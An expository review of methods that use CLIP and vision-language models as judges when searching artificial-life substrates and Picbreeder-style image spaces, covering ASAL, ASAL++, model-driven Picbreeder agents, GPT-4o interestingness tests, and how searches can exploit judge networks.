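Kumar and colleagues' system, ASAL, short for Automated Search for Artificial Life, uses a judge model, a trained network whose output stands in for a human verdict. The network is usually CLIP. Let I(θ, T) be the encoding of the picture that world θ shows at step T, and let W(p) be the encoding of a phrase p. The function sim measures how similar two encodings are, and equals 1 when they are identical. ASAL has three objectives:

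- *target*: find the θ that maximises the average over T of sim(I(θ, T), W(p_T))
- *open-endedness*: find the θ that minimises the average over T of the largest sim(I(θ, T), I(θ, T′)), where T′ < T
- *illumination*: find a set of worlds that minimises the average over θ and T of the largest sim(I(θ, T), I(θ′, T)), where θ′ ≠ θ

For the target objective, the designer supplies one phrase for the end of the rollout or several phrases for different times. The open-endedness objective penalises each frame for resembling its closest match among the earlier frames, which is a form of novelty search within a single rollout, using CLIP to compare frames. The illumination objective penalises each world for resembling its closest match among the other worlds in the set.

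The open-endedness score depends on how many frames the program compares. Suppose one world alternates for ever between two pictures with a similarity of 0, while another keeps changing slightly, so that each frame has a similarity of 0.98 to its closest earlier match. In the alternating world, the second frame resembles nothing earlier, but every later frame has an exact match, so the average similarity is 0.67 over four frames and 0.99 over 101. Because a lower average counts as more open-ended, the alternating world looks more open-ended over four frames, and the changing one does over 101.

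Kumar and colleagues tested the objectives on five substrates:

| Substrate | What the search can change | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Boids, simulated birds that steer by their neighbours | Weights of the network that steers every bird | Target, illumination |
| Particle Life, particles of several types that move one another | Strength of the effect of each type on each other type, and how close particles can get | Target, illumination |
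| Life-like cellular automata | 18 yes-or-no entries | Open-endedness |
| Lenia | 45 numbers in the rule and 3,072 in the starting pattern | Target, illumination |
| Neural cellular automata | Weights of the network inside every cell | A sequence of targets |

For single phrases, ASAL found many worlds whose final picture looked right. When it failed, it was usually because the substrate seemed unable to produce the picture. CLIP was also useful for measurement. After finding "a caterpillar" in Particle Life, the researchers varied the number of particles and found that caterpillars appeared only with at least 1,000. They then varied each parameter separately and found that the one most important to forming the caterpillar governed the interaction between green and yellow particles.

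Illumination in Lenia produced many new patterns that resembled cells and bacteria under a microscope. In Boids it rediscovered flocking and found birds that moved in circles or in snaking lines. The Lenia search space, however, was centred on a pattern that Chan had found, so the choice of where to look already depended partly on human taste.

### What the Game of Life's rank tells us

The researchers scored every Life-like rule for open-endedness. Such a rule specifies whether a dead cell comes alive and whether a live cell survives for each number of live neighbours from 0 to 8. That makes 18 yes-or-no entries, and so 2^18, or 262,144, rules. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%.

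Checking that the score places the Game of Life in the top 5% of rules is sensible, because a score that put it near the bottom would be hard to trust. But the top 5% contains about 13,100 rules, and watching each for ten seconds would take 36 hours. A random ranking would also have a one in 20 chance of placing the Game of Life there. It would be a stronger test to check whether the score gives high ranks to several rules that people already value, such as HighLife with its replicator.

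The other evidence for the score is partly circular. Kumar and colleagues plotted how three rules moved through CLIP's encodings during a rollout. The rule that ASAL had selected with CLIP moved farther than the Game of Life, while a rule selected by comparing pixels settled down. But ASAL had selected its rule for producing new CLIP encodings, so the plot mainly confirms that the search worked and cannot show that people would find the rule more interesting.

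To test whether the choice of CLIP mattered, the researchers repeated the illumination searches with DINOv2 and with raw pixels. Comparing the results by eye, they judged CLIP slightly better than DINOv2 at producing the kinds of variety people notice, and both better than pixels. Viewers who did not know which search had produced which pictures would have provided better evidence.

A second network can reveal the peculiarities of the first, as DINO did when the search in *Expedition & Expansion* exploited CLIP. However, Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that large networks may be converging on similar representations of the world. If so, two networks may share some mistakes, and their agreement is weaker evidence of how people would judge than it seems.

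### Why a narrow substrate limits gaming

Kumar and colleagues point out that the most expressive substrate would let the search set every pixel of a video, but that it would be useless for studying emergence. A search for a caterpillar could set the pixels to show one, or to show a meaningless pattern that happened to score highly, and neither result would reveal anything about what local rules can do.

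A narrow substrate makes it harder for a search to mislead a network that acts as judge. A colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, and a search that controls each one can make many small coordinated changes that mislead the network. A Life-like rule has only 18 entries and applies to every cell alike. The search cannot change one corner of the picture without affecting the rest, so a high score is more likely to reflect the rule's real behaviour.

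The protection is only partial, because nearly all the adjustable numbers in ASAL's version of Lenia belong to the starting pattern, so the search can build part of the desired result into that pattern before the rule is applied. Neural cellular automata are even less constrained, and Kumar and colleagues left them out of the open-endedness search because they suspected that such an expressive substrate might not produce meaningful structure.

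Even in a fixed list of rules, one can score well because CLIP's error happens to favour it, which is the weakest form of Goodhart's law. If CLIP's errors on the 262,144 rules were independent and normally distributed, the largest would on average be about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean.

One of ASAL's results shows why expressiveness matters. The researchers trained a neural cellular automaton to match "one cell" and later "two cells", and concluded that the resulting rule inherently enables self-replication. But the score depends only on how the pictures look at those times. A rule that draws a second cell from scratch, much as an earlier neural automaton drew a lizard, would score as well as one in which the first cell divides. Starting the rule with two cells and checking whether it produces four would help distinguish the two kinds of rule.

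### Models that choose what to look for

In ASAL, a person still writes the phrases. ASAL++, the method in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, uses a second model to write most of them. It begins with a phrase from a person, such as "a microbe", and uses ASAL to find a matching Lenia world. Gemma-3, a model that accepts video and text, then receives a video of that world and generates the next phrase. The search continues from the parameters already found.

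The researchers compared two versions, using nine starting phrases and eight rounds of 2,000 optimisation steps. In one, they optimised the world to match only the newest phrase, and in the other to match the whole list, with each phrase at its own time in the rollout. They again used CLIP to score the final worlds by how little each frame resembled its closest earlier frame.

With the newest phrase alone, the average score was 0.052, and scores rose by an average of 0.009 between the first round and the last. Seven of the nine runs improved. With the whole list, the average was 0.049 and the rise was 0.002, less than its margin of error of 0.004. By this measure, ASAL++ improves at best modestly on a single round of ASAL.

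The two versions differed most clearly in how the pattern changed between rounds, which the measure does not capture. Matching only the newest phrase led to abrupt jumps. In one run, a purple glider from the first round had disappeared by the second, and later rounds looked nothing like it. Matching the whole list gave more coherent sequences, such as a microbe that developed into clusters and then began to move, but it also got stuck more easily. In the run that began with "a flower", Gemma-3 repeated "fragment" in each of the last four rounds. In some worlds the pattern vanished and never returned.

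OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced in 2023, uses a language model to choose tasks for a learning agent. The designers wanted tasks that the agent could learn, but endless learnable tasks differ only trivially, so the model judges which ones people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do. *TerraLingua* objects that prompting a model to explore in this way builds in an agenda, so the novelty does not arise from the system itself. That may not be a drawback for a designer who wants useful skills, but it matters more to someone studying whether a world is open-ended by itself.

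### Models in place of Picbreeder's users

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and let vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, select the pictures. Ten agents worked at the same time on a shared archive. At the start of each session, an agent received 100 archived pictures, including the highest rated, the newest and some chosen at random. It branched from one of them or started from scratch, then selected parents from 15 pictures at a time. After 20 generations it had to publish and title one picture. Separate instances of the model rated the archived pictures from 1 to 5.

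The fixed length was a change from the original site, where the agents could decide when to stop. There, they published quickly and often, and many of their pictures were minor variations on one another.

Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated each version six times, normally with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used four measures:

- *object recall* takes 1,824 names of everyday objects and finds how closely the best picture in the archive matches each name, according to a network trained on captioned pictures
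- *visual spread* picks 100 pictures that are far apart and finds how large a circle around each must be for the circles to cover the whole archive
- *caption spread* does the same with one-sentence descriptions written by a model
- *tree balance* is low when agents keep branching from the same few pictures

| Version | Object recall | Visual spread | Caption spread | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
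| People on Picbreeder | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Random choices | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Standard agents | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| A quarter of selections made at random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Ten earlier steps in memory | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

The standard agents closed more than three-quarters of the gap between random choice and people on object recall, but did barely better than random choice on the two measures of spread. They could make recognisable pictures but kept making the same kinds, and their archives contained dozens of nearly identical foxes and fishbones. One of their lineages reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament, whereas the human lineage had reached one from a frog.

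The standard prompt told the agents to evolve pictures that resemble familiar real-world objects, although the researchers describe the agents as having no explicit objective. The prompt probably helped the agents' object recall, but it may also have narrowed their choices, whereas Picbreeder's visitors could make anything they liked.

Adding some random selections increased variety, but adding more made the pictures less legible. More memory did not always help. Agents that could recall the previous step did better than those with no memory, but when agents could recall ten steps, several runs filled their archives with near-identical views of soda cans. Agents with a full record of the session produced more varied output again, though they were also instructed to publish something new.

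The most effective change was to give agents different personalities. A language model wrote 1,000 short descriptions, such as a bored teenager or someone who dislikes images that feel heavy, and each session used one at random. With only ten personalities, agents tended to occupy separate corners of the archive. One agent, looking for the colour of terracotta, published many almost identical dull red squares. With 1,000, an agent often had to branch from a picture that suited a different personality, which may be why the archive became more varied.

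The newer Gemini 3 Pro, in its preview version, scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro on object recall, and its pictures also looked worse to the researchers. It kept refining certain forms, especially mushrooms. A designer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will improve a search, although comparing one pair of models on one task doesn't show that newer models generally make worse judges.

Replacing people with a model did not make selection cheap. A run the size of the human archive, with full memory, cost about $10,000, or roughly five cents for each generation of 15 pictures. Abdullahu and Grabner paid people one cent to compare two photographs. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that a model's main advantage is that it can run without stopping.

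Earle and colleagues also examined the network behind a skull from one of the model-driven runs. Changing single connections mostly altered the skull smoothly, so the network behaved more like the human-evolved Skull than like the copy trained by gradient descent. However, no connection neatly opened the mouth or closed an eye. The skulls and training methods both differed, so this is only weak evidence that selection by models can produce networks that later discoveries can build on.

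### How closely models and people agree

Abdullahu and Grabner tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on the photographs they had shown to people. They first asked whether individual pictures were interesting. People and GPT-4o both answered yes for nearly every picture, so the answers could not guide a search.

Comparing pairs was more informative, but GPT-4o had a strong bias towards the second picture. For 36% of pairs, it chose the second picture both before and after the researchers swapped the two. After they removed those pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of people 66.2% of the time, and 73.8% of the time where at least four of the five people had agreed. If the removed pairs had counted as coin tosses, the overall figure would have been about 60%.

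GPT-4o was also much more consistent than people, giving the same answer at least four times out of five on 95.5% of pairs, compared with 56.3% for people. A search that relied on it would therefore apply consistent preferences. Telling it to answer as a man or woman from a certain continent and age group did not change any of its choices on the 116 pairs that remained in that test. In Picbreeder, by contrast, personalities made the archive more varied. The personality descriptions there were more unusual and could influence every step of a long session.

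GPT-4o and people disagreed in partly systematic ways. GPT-4o favoured bright colours and action in pictures that people never chose. In one pair it chose a metal sculpture of an insect, while all five people chose a bird. Agreement was lowest for pictures of musicians and other performers on stage.

The study also tested a simpler judge, closer to ASAL, that used CLIP to measure how well each photograph matched 250 descriptions of interesting pictures. Where people mostly agreed, this judge matched them 60.3% of the time. Counting comments on the photo-sharing site Flickr did better, at 68.0%. ASAL uses CLIP somewhat differently, comparing frames or searching for particular objects, but the result is still a reason to doubt that closeness in CLIP's encodings captures what people find interesting.

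These figures come from everyday photographs, which resemble such models' training data. A search in Lenia produces a different kind of picture and selects those with extreme scores, so agreement on everyday photographs is weak evidence of how a model will judge the selected patterns.

### How a search games a judge model

In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune evolved pictures to raise the confidence of image classifiers. The classifiers labelled the resulting pictures as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence, but people could not recognise them as anything. One network classified white static as a lion. Some of the pictures came from the same type of drawing network that people had used in Picbreeder to find a butterfly and a skull, so whether the pictures were recognisable depended largely on whether people or classifiers selected them.

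Those classifiers could only choose from a fixed list of labels. Later models can describe a picture freely, but Earle and colleagues' experiment suggests that selection can still produce images that these models describe wrongly. The runs with many personalities had the highest caption spread, above that of people on Picbreeder, but busy grey patterns that people could not interpret made up 10–20% of the archive. These patterns were almost absent from the other versions.

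Earle and colleagues suspect that these patterns accidentally act like adversarial images, which mislead a network but mean nothing to people. Agents with different preferences may each have found something in the same noise and kept it. If the captioning model then described similar patterns in very different words, the archive would look more varied than it was. The researchers suggest captioning each picture several times to see whether the descriptions agree. Until someone does this, the measure cannot show that the agents matched human variety.

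A search can exploit other weaknesses without special pictures. If it had always placed its new candidate second, GPT-4o would often have chosen that candidate, whatever it looked like. Asking in both orders and discarding inconsistent answers removes this advantage but doubles the number of queries. Earle and colleagues also tried scoring how closely each picture in the archive resembled some object, but found that agents could raise the score by filling the archive with copies of one good picture.

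### Keeping the judge outside the world

*TerraLingua* avoids part of this problem because its judge works only from the records, so the agents never learn their scores and cannot try to raise them. For each note an agent writes, the judge receives all the earlier notes and gives a novelty score from 0 to 5. The researchers average five such scores.

The examples show strengths and weaknesses of this method. The first note in one run, "Hello, I'm alive!", scored 5 because nothing came before it, while a greeting one step later scored 1. A threat to trespassers scored 4.8. In a separate analysis, the judge sorted notes by their role and put some in its lowest category despite words such as "CRITICAL" and "EMERGENCY", because they contained only routine information.

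The researchers also used the judge to trace which notes had influenced later ones. When food was plentiful, 1.06% of notes were highly novel, compared with 0.21% in the standard world, where food was scarce. But the longest chain of notes that built on one another averaged 102 links with plentiful food and 175 in the standard world. The researchers concluded that the extra novelty came from noisier writing rather than from agents developing earlier ideas.

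A designer who uses a judge's scores to choose between worlds can still be misled by them when the judge is separate from the agents. A search over TerraLingua's settings that maximised the share of highly novel notes would select plentiful food, even though agents with plentiful food built less on one another's work.
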